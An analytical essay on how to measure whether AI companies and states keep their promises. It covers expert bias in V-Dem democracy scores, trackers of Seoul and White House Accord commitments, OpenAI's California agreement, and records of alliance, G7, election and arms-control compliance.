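V-Dem's model handles differences between experts well, but not changes that all experts share. This is because its formula contains thresholds and true levels only as the difference between them, τ − *z*. If every expert's thresholds rise by 0.5, their answers change exactly as they would if the country's true level had fallen by 0.5.

V-Dem had reported that the democracy enjoyed by the average person in the world was back to its 1986 level. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng argued that experts may have started to judge their own countries more harshly because news coverage of democratic decline had increased greatly. If so, the change in the scores would be the real change plus the change in the experts' bias.

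To test for a real decline, they looked at indicators that need little judgement. They reasoned that if leaders were undermining democracy around the world, ruling parties should be losing fewer elections. But the rate at which ruling parties lose rose until about 2000 and has shown no clear trend since. Winners' shares of votes and of seats in parliament have mostly fallen since 1980. The number of journalists jailed for their work has increased since the early 2000s, while the number murdered has fallen since about 2008. An average of a dozen such indicators (excluding the figures on journalists) was almost as high in 2020 as it had ever been, though it looks worse when larger countries are given more weight.

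One of their indicators is close to a measure of promise-keeping by states. Between 2000 and 2018, there were 234 cases in which a leader reached the end of a term and could not legally run again. In 60 of them (26%), the leader seriously tried to get around the limit, and 34 of those attempts succeeded. A term limit is a law, not a leader's own promise, but this is a good way to count because it includes only cases in which the limit was tested. The figures show no clear trend over time.

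#### The reply from V-Dem

Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues replied for V-Dem in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They mainly object that Little and Meng measured something different from what V-Dem measures. Elected leaders now tend to weaken courts, the press and civil society gradually, and seldom stuff ballot boxes, so counting how often leaders lose elections can miss much of the damage. Among more democratic countries, the correlation between Little and Meng's index and V-Dem's is only 0.16. V-Dem's figures show clear declines in 32 countries between 2012 and 2022 and clear improvements in 11.

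Knutsen and colleagues also gave reasons to doubt that experts' pessimism affects V-Dem's scores much. The experts answer narrow questions about countries they know well, such as how much violence there was in an election, rather than rating "democracy" as such, and they use scales with written definitions. V-Dem's model gives less weight to an expert whose answers move against everyone else's. Since 2020, new experts who rate recent years have also had to rate selected dates back to 1900, which should give them a longer perspective. But Knutsen and colleagues accept that if all the experts on a country became stricter together, the model probably could not correct for it.

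Vignettes could help with only part of this problem. If experts rate the same imaginary country lower than they did five years earlier, their standards have risen, because the country hasn't changed. But news coverage could also make experts believe worse things about a real country while their standards stay the same. Vignettes wouldn't detect that, because they give experts all the facts they need.

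#### An experiment on the experts

Several of the V-Dem researchers later tested the idea on their own experts. For *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 334 of them, about a fifth of those who worked on the 2024 round. Of those surveyed, 88% thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. Experts who were more pessimistic about the world were also more pessimistic about their own country, but this doesn't show which belief influenced the other.

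The researchers therefore randomly chose about half of the experts to answer the question about the world first, so that global decline would be on their minds when they rated their own country. On a scale from 0 (democracy there had declined substantially) to 1 (it had improved substantially), these experts gave an average of 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the others. The difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.02).

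The survey also asked whether restaurants in the expert's country had improved. Experts who had just been thinking about global democracy averaged 0.63, compared with 0.71 for the rest, a significant difference (−0.14 to −0.02). Marquardt and colleagues conclude that pessimism can affect experts' judgments of subjects outside their expertise, but not of the subject they know best.

The results don't support a conclusion that strong. The two confidence intervals mostly overlap, so the effect on democracy could be as large as the effect on restaurants. The treatment was also mild, because both groups had been reading about democratic decline for years and one question asked a minute earlier adds little to that. The experiment is good evidence that a brief reminder does not greatly change experts' answers, but it can't show what effect a decade of bad news has had on them.

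The experts' actual ratings are more reassuring. On questions related to liberal democracy, the ratings followed experts' views of their own country more closely than their views of the world, as would be expected if they relied mostly on local knowledge. Their views of their own country could still be biased, though.

*Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, by Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, which two of the V-Dem researchers co-wrote, gives some support to both sides. It used observable facts to predict the expert scores, and found no change or at most a modest decline in the average level of democracy. In a later reply, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng wrote that they had wanted to start a debate about measurement, not to settle how global democracy had changed. A small real decline that experts have somewhat exaggerated would fit most of the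 evidence.

The AI Safety Index has the same problem, with far fewer experts. Of the eight companies graded in the previous edition, four received a lower grade in Summer 2026 and only Meta received a higher one. The companies may have got worse, but the institute had also added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and the reviewers may have become stricter as the models became more powerful. Higher standards would be reasonable if the dangers have grown, but then a company could do the same as the year before and get a lower grade. The institute could find out how much standards have changed by having the reviewers regrade a few of the previous edition's evidence files, with the names removed, mixed in with the next set.

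## Records of individual promises made by AI companies

A case record lists a company's promises one at a time, with the date and outcome of each, rather than grading the company as a whole. A reader who doubts one entry can check it without redoing the rest. Case records are slow to compile, but they measure promise-keeping more directly than a checklist of published practices or a panel's impression does.

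### How to build a record

The scorer should record a promise when the company makes it, before anyone knows how it will turn out. This requires a rule for what counts as a promise, for example that someone with authority made the statement in public and that the statement names an action. It also requires a rule for splitting statements into separate promises, because one sentence often contains several. For example, a company that promises to form an internal team and hire an auditor could do one and not the other.

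Each entry needs the exact wording, the due date and the evidence that would settle it. If the company gave no date, the scorer picks a review date and announces it in advance. Due dates are easy to overlook in long documents. For instance, OpenAI says in its safety framework that it will review the document at least once a year. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, pointed out in September 2026 that the latest version was 17 months old. OpenAI may have reviewed the framework and changed nothing, which would keep the promise, so the scorer would have to ask for evidence of a review.

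Companies rewrite their web pages, so the scorer also saves a dated copy of each one. When a promise comes due, two people separately code the outcome using written rules, such as the seven outcomes defined earlier. The scorer then shows the company the entry and lets it reply before publication. The scorer publishes the reply but changes the code only if the reply contains new evidence. After publishing a story on the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune moved OpenAI's denial higher and changed the headline to make clear that the company contested the charge. Including the company's reply from the start reduces the need for such corrections.

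A record should list all of a developer's promises, because a count of breaches alone can make the wrong developer look less reliable. Suppose a large developer has made 40 promises and outsiders know of 4 breaches, while a small developer has made 5 promises and outsiders know of 1. Counting only breaches makes the large developer look four times as bad, even though it is known to have broken 10% of its promises and the small one 20%.

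Even those rates could mislead. If only 10 of the large developer's promises have come due, and all 5 of the small one's have, the breach rates are 40% and 20%, and the large developer looks worse again. Nobody can work out either rate without a list of the promises that attracted no attention. The number of known breaches also depends on who is looking, and journalists read a famous company's documents more closely than an obscure one's. (A single breach in five is too little to predict much from in any case.)

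### The Seoul commitments

The 2024 Seoul commitments are the easiest company promises to score, because they required a public document by a deadline. Sixteen companies signed on 21 May 2024. According to AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they agreed to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February, three days before the deadline.

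METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list of the frameworks. The publication dates are blank in saved copies of the list, so the copies do not directly show which companies published on time. An early edition of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still includes the version of OpenAI's framework that the company replaced in April 2025. It lists finished frameworks from nine of the original sixteen companies and a draft from xAI.

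The Midas Project's grades suggest that these ten met the deadline, at least with a draft. The group put its Seoul Commitment Tracker online on the day of the deadline and announced nine days later that six companies had received an F. Six of the original signatories also have no framework for severe risks on METR's list. If those are the six that failed, the other ten had already published something.

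The table combines the early list with METR's edition of December 2025.

| Outcome | Original sixteen | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished framework, probably by the deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Magic |
| Draft at first, finished later | xAI | |
| Finished framework later | | Nvidia |
| A related document, but no framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung | |
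| Nothing by December 2025 | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Z.ai (then Zhipu) | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Of the original sixteen, nine probably kept the promise on time, one kept it late and six had not kept it after a year and a half. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The Future of Life Institute found in June 2026 that Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework.

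The companies that joined in February need a different due date, because they had only three days, which is too short to write a serious framework. The original signatories had just under nine months. The same allowance would have given the newcomers until about the end of October 2025, and 01.AI and MiniMax missed that date too.

Some of the six could object that the commitments cover only "frontier" models, which the text defines as matching or exceeding the most advanced ones. A phone maker might say it has no such model and so had nothing to publish. This argument is reasonable for the testing promises but weaker for the framework, since the company knew what it made when it signed and could have published a page explaining which future models its framework would cover. A scorer should record these entries as broken and print the objection beside them.

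#### How the Midas Project graded the companies

The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the sixteen companies had failed to fulfil every component of the commitment in public. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. The group considered the risk thresholds vague and incomplete even in policies published on time, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft. Its director, Johnston, wrote that both compliance and quality were much worse than he had hoped, and that the policies differed mostly in how vague they were.

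A letter grade combines two complaints, one about whether a company published its framework on time and one about what the framework contains. A company that publishes a vague framework on time has kept its promise to publish, but it may have broken a promise about the content. The Seoul text sets requirements for the content, including that companies commit not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds.

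METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve published frameworks and conditions for halting deployment in nine. The six with both are from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. xAI's framework has no condition for halting development, and Cohere's has neither kind. Anthropic has since withdrawn its general pledge to pause.

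METR's six companies are probably not the same six that satisfied the Midas Project, because the Midas Project names Meta among those that fell short. METR looked at later versions and checked only whether an element was present, while the Midas Project graded how well each company had done it. Readers can see this from the separate items but not from the grades. The grades have circulated more widely than the items, though. For example, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, cites the tracker.

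### The standing trackers

When the Seoul commitments came out, people paid almost no attention to whether companies followed their safety plans, according to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post from that month. A few small projects have since tried to track this.

The Midas Project's Watchtower logs changes to the policies that AI companies publish on their websites. The log helps a scorer establish which wording was in force on a given day. The Midas Project states that it takes no direct donations from companies in the industries it monitors or from their leaders. That removes an obvious conflict of interest, but the group also campaigns against some of the companies whose promises it tracks. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Johnston discussed borrowing tactics from animal-rights watchdogs, as well as the subpoena his group had received from OpenAI. The group's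 entries on OpenAI may well be accurate, but someone outside the dispute should code them again.

AI Lab Watch is largely the work of one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, who launched it in 2024 with a list of actions he thought AI companies should take. The archive of his *AI Lab Watch* newsletter shows that he added a page on companies' commitments in May 2024, one on their integrity that July, and a new scorecard in May 2025. The newsletter seems to have stopped after September 2025. Reletter's directory entry for *AI Lab Watch* showed in June 2026 that the last issue was nine months old. A project that depends on one person is poorly suited to recording promises that come due in several years.

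METR's list is narrower. It links to each framework and names the signatories that have none. METR warns that listing a document does not mean endorsing its contents. It also offers to help companies write frameworks and has published sample drafts, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with those companies. This matters little when checking whether a framework exists, since anyone can follow the link, but it would matter more if METR graded how well companies followed their frameworks.

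### Three contested promises

#### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It set up a team called Superalignment to do this work and dissolved it the following year. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a website by critics of the company, lists Superalignment as the first of four safety teams that OpenAI closed in about two years.

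Many people regard the pledge as broken. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said when he resigned in May 2024 that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. But a commenter on *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, the project's launch post, reported hearing OpenAI employees outside the team complain that it had too much. Leike's account is first-hand, unlike the commenter's, but neither person said how much computing power the team received.

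The pledge may also have required less than it seemed to. If a company has 100 units of computing power when it makes such a pledge and 1,000 units four years later, it has to provide 20 units, or 2% of its later total. Another commenter made this point about OpenAI, calling the minimum consistent with the pledge "quite little".

The four years end in July 2027, so the entry should be "untested" for now. Closing the team does not by itself break the pledge, because other teams could use the computing power for the same purpose. But it makes it harder to trace how much is used, and without figures from OpenAI the entry will probably become "disputed" then.

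#### Google's documentation of Gemini 2.5 Pro

The Seoul signatories also affirmed that they would publicly report their models' capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and about three weeks later published a model card, a short document describing the model and its tests. Critics accused Google of breaking its commitments. Google answered that the first release was experimental and that it meant to publish the card when the model became generally available.

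The AGORA copy of the Seoul text gives no date for such reports. Google did eventually report, so it kept the promise to report, but the timing should be marked "disputed". The signatories did not agree in Seoul to publish documentation on the first day that the public can use a model, whatever the company calls the release. That would be a sensible rule for the next agreement, since users need the documentation by then if its purpose is to warn them.

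#### xAI's safety framework

xAI was late in publishing its framework. Whether the framework contains what xAI promised is a separate entry. It has conditions for halting deployment but, in METR's analysis, none for halting development, so "kept in part" seems right. Stein-Perlman called the framework "dreadful" in a post that Reletter excerpts, and wrote that xAI had not replied to him. The record should print "no reply" in the space for the company's answer and draw no conclusion from it.

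### OpenAI's agreement with California

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI made a more detailed set of promises. In return, California's attorney general agreed not to object to its restructuring as a for-profit corporation controlled by the original nonprofit. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) has numbered clauses, can end only with both parties' consent, and sends disputes to a court in San Francisco.

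Not For Private Gain went through the agreement clause by clause in September 2026 and gave each of twenty provisions a status.

| Status | Provisions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model. |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Directors who sit on both boards take yearly training in their duties. |
| Partially compliant | 1 | OpenAI continues to reduce risks to teenagers. |
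| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | A majority of the corporation's directors are independent. |
| Uncertain | 1 | The corporation has three committees made up of independent directors. |
| To be determined | 2 | A second director sits only on the nonprofit's board. |

OpenAI's compliance rate depends heavily on how a scorer treats the eight provisions in the "presumed" row, where evidence is missing. Excluding the two provisions that were not yet due, OpenAI complied with 5 of 18 (28%) if a scorer demands proof, as Wang and colleagues did for the White House commitments, or 13 of 18 (72%) if a scorer presumes compliance where there is no sign of a breach. The coalition gave the eight provisions their own label, which is better than either method.

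Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for information had caused other delays. This testimony is the best evidence in the record, and few outsiders would have learned what it revealed from OpenAI's publications.

Some of the unfavourable codes are debatable. One clause says that the corporation's charter must require directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, in matters of safety and security. Not For Private Gain accepts that the charter does this but codes the clause "potentially noncompliant", citing incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face as reasons to doubt that the company gives safety enough priority. Two entries would be clearer, one recording that OpenAI put the rule in the charter as promised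 and the other that it is unknown whether the directors follow it.

The agreement includes a clause on independent directors but lets the corporation's own board determine whether a director has a relationship that could compromise his or her judgement. The coalition objects that several directors run companies that do business with OpenAI. But if the board has decided that these directors are independent, it is hard to prove a breach of the clause, however unwise the decision.

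#### A year later

OpenAI had one year to find a director besides Kolter who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, nearly seven weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* describes this as the bare minimum, done "at the last minute", and notes that the other nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards. The overlap is a fair reason to criticize the agreement, but this promise should be recorded as "kept".

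The critics also disagree about the mission. The *Report Card* faults OpenAI for removing explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring, while Not For Private Gain codes the agreement's mission clause as "compliant". The agreement protects the mission as worded in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation at the time. A change to the wording elsewhere, or before the agreement, may be a bad sign without breaking that clause.

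The corporation must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. When Not For Private Gain wrote in September, OpenAI had not published one, and the coalition expected the first soon after the restructuring's anniversary in late October.

Most of the people evaluating the agreement had opposed the restructuring or wanted tougher terms. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) quotes Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, who saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest", and describes a coalition of more than 60 nonprofits that wanted OpenAI's assets moved to an independent body. The signatories of the clause-by-clause review include Nathan Calvin of Encode, which OpenAI had subpoenaed. The attorney general's office is in a better position to judge, because it must receive timely information about the company's operations and the corporation's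 senior staff must be available to meet it every quarter, although what it hears in those meetings is not public.

### Promises open in December 2026

#### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

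Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic became more open as they went on.

Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for its evaluators. METR is so far the only one in the top tier, and most of the others will have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's permission to publish its review of a chapter in the company's August risk report.

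Anthropic has therefore kept its promise to admit evaluators. Its promise to let them publish freely is untested until METR finds something Anthropic would prefer to keep quiet. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic chose METR, and banks do not choose their inspectors.

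OpenAI's pledge has no due date, so the scorer should keep it open and announce a review date, such as September 2027, a year after Altman made the pledge. The entry should include the terms of evaluators' access from the start, because otherwise a company could admit evaluators who see little and publish nothing, and still claim to have matched Anthropic.

#### The White House Accord

The Accord of 29 September is one page long, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). It had no dates until 3 December, when the White House announced a schedule after meeting the six companies. CNA's report of the meeting includes two promises besides the team, the auditor and the board committee.

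| Undertaking | Due | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | The team's name, head and starting date |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The auditor's name and the date of the contract |
| Announce a process for internal controls, including controls that stop models from entering systems in unexpected ways | 31 December 2026 | The announcement |
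| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | The standards, or an auditor's statement that they exist |
| "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | The date of the meeting |

In early December, all five undertakings were untested. The record needs thirty entries, one for each undertaking by each of the six companies, because one company might hire an auditor on time while another does not. The scorer should also decide before the end of January how to read "aim to".

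Even thirty entries marked "kept" would show only that the companies had set up the oversight they had promised. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), another law firm's note, says the auditors are to assess whether the controls work and the board committees are to enforce repairs, but the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism of its own. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited audits of this kind and would benefit from a stricter rule, but the question is a good one, because a company that picks an auditor with no experience of testing AI models has still kept its promise to hire one.

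Once the auditors start work, a scorer could add entries such as whether each company publishes a summary of the findings and fixes the faults its auditor reports. The Accord does not clearly promise publication, so a company that did not publish the findings would not be in breach. The first official account may come from the federal Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October and which is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

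## Records of promises made by states

Researchers and governments have compiled four kinds of records of the promises states make to one another and to their own voters. The records differ in what counts as one promise and what counts as keeping it.

| Record | One entry | Counted as kept when |
|---|---|---|
| Alliances | One alliance that a war has put to the test | The ally fights, or stays out, as the treaty requires |
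| Summit pledges | One member's conduct on one pledge in the year after a summit | The member takes enough actions of the kinds the scorers list |
| Election pledges | One specific pledge by one party | The government does what the party said before the next election |
| Arms control | One state's conduct under one agreement | A government or an inspectorate finds no violation |

### Alliances

A military alliance is a written agreement in which states promise to help each other in a war, to stay neutral, not to attack each other, or to consult in a crisis. To find out whether allies keep these promises, researchers use lists of past wars, identify which alliances the fighting states belonged to, and check what their allies did. They record a separate entry for each alliance that a war triggers.

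The first studies measured only whether allies joined their partners' wars. *Interstate Alliances* (Sabrosky 1980) covered 1816 to 1965 and found that a minority did. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023), a review for Norway's defence research institute, gives Sabrosky's figure as 27% in the text and 20% in a footnote. It gives 23% for another early study, by Siverson and King.

Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, checked what each treaty required and found that allies kept their commitments 74.5% of the time in the period before 1945. Many treaties apply only to a war against a particular enemy or in a particular region, and many do not oblige anyone to fight. The older method counted an ally that stayed out of a war as unreliable, even if it had promised to stay neutral.

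An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose wars test twelve alliances:

- In three, the ally fights as promised.
- In five, the ally stays out, having promised only neutrality.
- In two, the ally stays out because the treaty covers a different enemy.
- In two, the ally stays out although it had promised to fight.

The older method gives 3 out of 12, or 25%. Reading the treaties gives 8 out of 10, or 80%, for the same behavior, because it excludes the two treaties that did not apply and counts the five neutral allies as having kept their promises.

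The second figure measures promise-keeping better, but it counts a kept promise to stay out of a war the same as a kept promise to join one, and staying out is usually much easier. A state that wants to know whether its ally will fight should look only at promises to fight.

#### The fall after 1945

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War*, applied Leeds and colleagues' rule to a longer period, 1816 to 2003. As Storm reports their results, states honoured 50% of alliances of all types and 41.18% of defence pacts, which are promises to help an ally that comes under attack. She also cites a figure of 13.95% without saying which years it covers. Her own counts of the cases make it possible to work that out, because both percentages correspond to whole numbers of cases:

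| Period | Defence pacts tested | Honoured | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1944 | 59 | 36 | 61% |
| 1945–2003 | 43 | 6 | 14% |
| Whole period | 102 | 42 | 41% |

Before 1945, states honoured most of their defence pacts when war broke out, but afterwards they honoured about one in seven. The choice of period therefore changes the measured rate about as much as the coding rule does.

The later figure rests on less evidence than 43 cases would suggest. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025) uses updated data to estimate that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by wars over two hundred years. It too finds a lower rate after the Second World War, particularly for alliances with many members, but that result is largely due to a small number of closely related cases.

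When Honduras and El Salvador went to war in 1969, the United States had promised to defend both, because all three countries belonged to the Organization of American States and the Rio Treaty. If it had fought for one, it would have broken its promise to the other. Storm counts this war as two of the five tests of American alliances between 1945 and 2003, and in Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data the United States failed all five.

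Another of the five is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, when China shelled islands held by Taiwan. The United States sent warships and escorted Taiwanese supply convoys but did not join the fighting. Under the data's rules, a state takes part in a war only if it loses at least 100 people in battle or contributes at least 1,000 troops, so this help did not count. Yet almost all American defence treaties with a single country require each side only to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes", and escorting convoys is arguably such an act. The treaty with Taiwan also named Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores but not the islands under fire. A careful scorer would record the case as disputed.

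#### Alliances that nobody tests

The main weakness of the alliance data is that they leave out alliances that never face a war. By Storm's count, wars tested 53% of the defence alliances active between 1816 and 1944 but only 19% of those active between 1945 and 2003. The data include only interstate wars with at least 500 battle deaths within twelve months. They omit the attacks of 11 September 2001, the only time NATO has invoked its mutual defence clause, because the attackers were not a state.

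An aggressor is more likely to attack a country whose allies look unreliable. The wars that occur therefore probably test mostly weak alliances, and the strongest ones are missing from the data because they deter attacks. Storm proposes counting an alliance as reliable if it deters an attack.

This would replace one error with another. An alliance can go unchallenged because its members deterred an attacker or because nobody wanted to attack, and the two cases look the same in the record. It seems better to record such an alliance as untested and to report the number of untested alliances next to the rate. Storm's other suggestion, to record degrees of support and not only whether an ally went to war, is easier to adopt and would give the United States some credit for the convoys of 1958.

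### Summit pledges

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies and the European Union, make dozens of promises at their annual summit. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has scored a selection of them every year since 1996. Its volunteer analysts, some of them students, search public documents and news reports for what each member did after the summit. They give +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply or acting against the pledge.

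The group converts its average scores into percentages by adding one and halving the result, so +1 becomes 100%, 0 becomes 50% and −1 becomes 0%. The latest edition, *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), scores 20 pledges from the June 2025 summit in Canada. The average was +0.61, or 80%.

It is easy to read this as meaning that members kept 80% of their promises, but a pledge that every member half kept would also score 50%. The individual scores show how the members reached their percentages:

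| Member | Published score | Full compliance | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 95% | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Canada | 93% | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 90% | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Germany | 78% | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Italy | 78% | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| France | 73% | 11 | 7 | 2 |
| United States | 73% | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Japan | 65% | 7 | 12 | 1 |

Members fully complied in 106 of the 160 cases, or 66%. Japan fully kept only 7 of its 20 promises, although its score of 65% could be misread as keeping about two in three. The United States and France both score 73%, but the United States has more full successes and more outright failures.

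Politicians quote the compliance percentage as a success rate. In 2015 the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, told reporters that independent institutions monitored which G7 objectives "we actually achieve", and she cited a compliance rate of about 80%. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen reprint her remark at the front of their full report.

#### What earns a +1

The analysts have to turn diplomatic language into scoring rules. One 2025 pledge was to support initiatives, exchange best practices and promote policies that train people, including women and "communities left behind by globalization", for jobs in quantum technology. The scoring guide breaks the pledge into nine elements. A member can get full marks, a +1, without doing everything in the pledge, but it must address both groups, take at least three strong actions covering at least two of the three types, and support at least three of four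 areas of skill.

The evidence for Canada's score of +1 begins with C$656,053 for a project to help women with episodic disabilities at work. The project is relevant to women's employment but has no obvious connection with quantum technology. A government as large as Canada's will nearly always have spent money on something that loosely fits a broad pledge, whether or not its leader went to the summit.

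Vague pledges can receive high compliance scores. At the 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, G7 leaders reiterated their commitment to "the vision" of a two-state solution for Israel and Palestine. Rudolph and MacKellar (2025), in *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report*, gave every member full marks for it. They also gave a perfect score to a much firmer promise, to launch loans that would provide Ukraine with about $50 billion by the end of the year. The two pledges count equally toward the average, though the second is far better evidence that the G7 keeps its word.

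The lowest score in 2025, 31%, went to a pledge to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, with a set of minimum criteria. No member fully complied. Because the pledge was to produce something that either exists or doesn't, it is harder to count loosely related spending as compliance.

#### Changes from year to year

The average was 90% for the 2021 and 2022 summits, 96% for 2023, 92% for 2024 and 80% for 2025. Members may have become less dependable in 2025, or the group may have picked harder pledges, since it scores different ones each year. It selected 20 of 148 pledges in 2025 and 20 of 469 in 2024 because it considered them priorities, so the averages are not based on a random sample.

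Comparing scores within one cycle avoids this problem because the pledges stay the same. Rudolph and MacKellar report that the American score on the Apulia pledges fell from 95% in December 2024 to 75% in May 2025, while every other member's score rose or stayed level. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the two scores. A score for "the United States" therefore combines the conduct of the government that made the promises with that of a successor that did not.

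#### Scores for AI

Scott's *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation* dates G7 leaders' first commitments on AI to 2018. In 2025 they made a record 70 commitments on digital subjects, of which about 47 (just over 67%) concerned AI. Two of the Research Group's twenty priority pledges for that year mention AI. The first was to sustain investment in programmes that help smaller businesses adopt AI, and the second was to use AI in energy systems and supply chains. Both scored 88% for compliance. Japan complied only partly with both, as did the United States with the first and the United Kingdom with the second. A 2024 pledge to ensure that AI fosters equal opportunities at work scored 94%.

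All three are promises to spread AI or its benefits. None required a government to restrain itself or its companies, so high scores on them are weak evidence of whether a G7 member would keep a promise to halt a dangerous training run.

Scott puts average compliance at 74% for the 22 commitments on digital technology, AI and quantum that the group has assessed, compared with 78% for all subjects. The averages she gives for the eight members come to about 77%, so the gap may be smaller or nonexistent.

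### Election pledges

The largest body of data covers promises that governments make to their voters. Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017), in *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, combined studies of more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. They counted a statement as a pledge only if it committed the party to an action or outcome that a researcher could later check, which would include "we will build 10,000 homes" but not "we will stand up for families." Coders recorded whether the government had fulfilled each pledge fully, partly or not at all.

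Many parties that entered government were highly likely to fulfil their pledges, and much more likely than parties that stayed in opposition. This contradicts the common belief that politicians routinely break their promises. Parties that governed alone had the highest fulfilment rates, with or without a parliamentary majority. In coalitions, a party was more likely to fulfil a pledge if it held the post of prime minister or if a partner had made a similar pledge.

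When judging promises between states, it is useful to separate a government's willingness to keep a promise from its power to do so. A coalition party may sincerely promise a tax cut and find that its partner will not vote for it. Similarly, a president can promise at a summit to fund AI safety research and then fail to get the money from the legislature. A scorer should record both promises as broken, but anyone using the record to decide how far to rely on the next promise would want to know whose approval it needs.

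The main weakness is that each pledge counts equally. A government that keeps nine small promises and breaks the one that won it the election has a fulfillment rate of 90%. A pledge to leave a policy as it is also counts as much as a pledge to change it, although the first usually requires no legislation. Coders also exclude vague statements, so the results cover only promises that can be checked, which may not be the ones voters remember best.

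### Arms control

Records of whether states keep arms control agreements depend on who is allowed to inspect their missiles and laboratories. These are easier to hide than a tax cut, which voters can usually see.

The US State Department publishes an annual report called *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements and Commitments*. For each agreement, it states whether the department considers particular countries compliant. It gives no overall compliance rate, and a rate calculated from its findings would be misleading because the department concentrates on countries it suspects. The department also assesses the United States and regularly finds it in compliance with all its obligations.

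The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, signed in 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the State Department found that Russia had tested such a missile. Russia denied it and accused the United States of breaking the treaty, partly by installing missile-defence launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire banned missiles. The United States rejected that accusation. Because each party judged the other, a dataset would list a different violator depending on whether it used American findings or Russian statements.

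The two accusations aren't necessarily equally credible. NATO governments endorsed the American finding, and some had their own intelligence services. But they were also American allies, and the public never saw most of the evidence. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 and later that month tested a ground-launched missile with a range the treaty had banned. The treaty had ended by then, so the test was not a breach, and it isn't evidence of which side had complied before.

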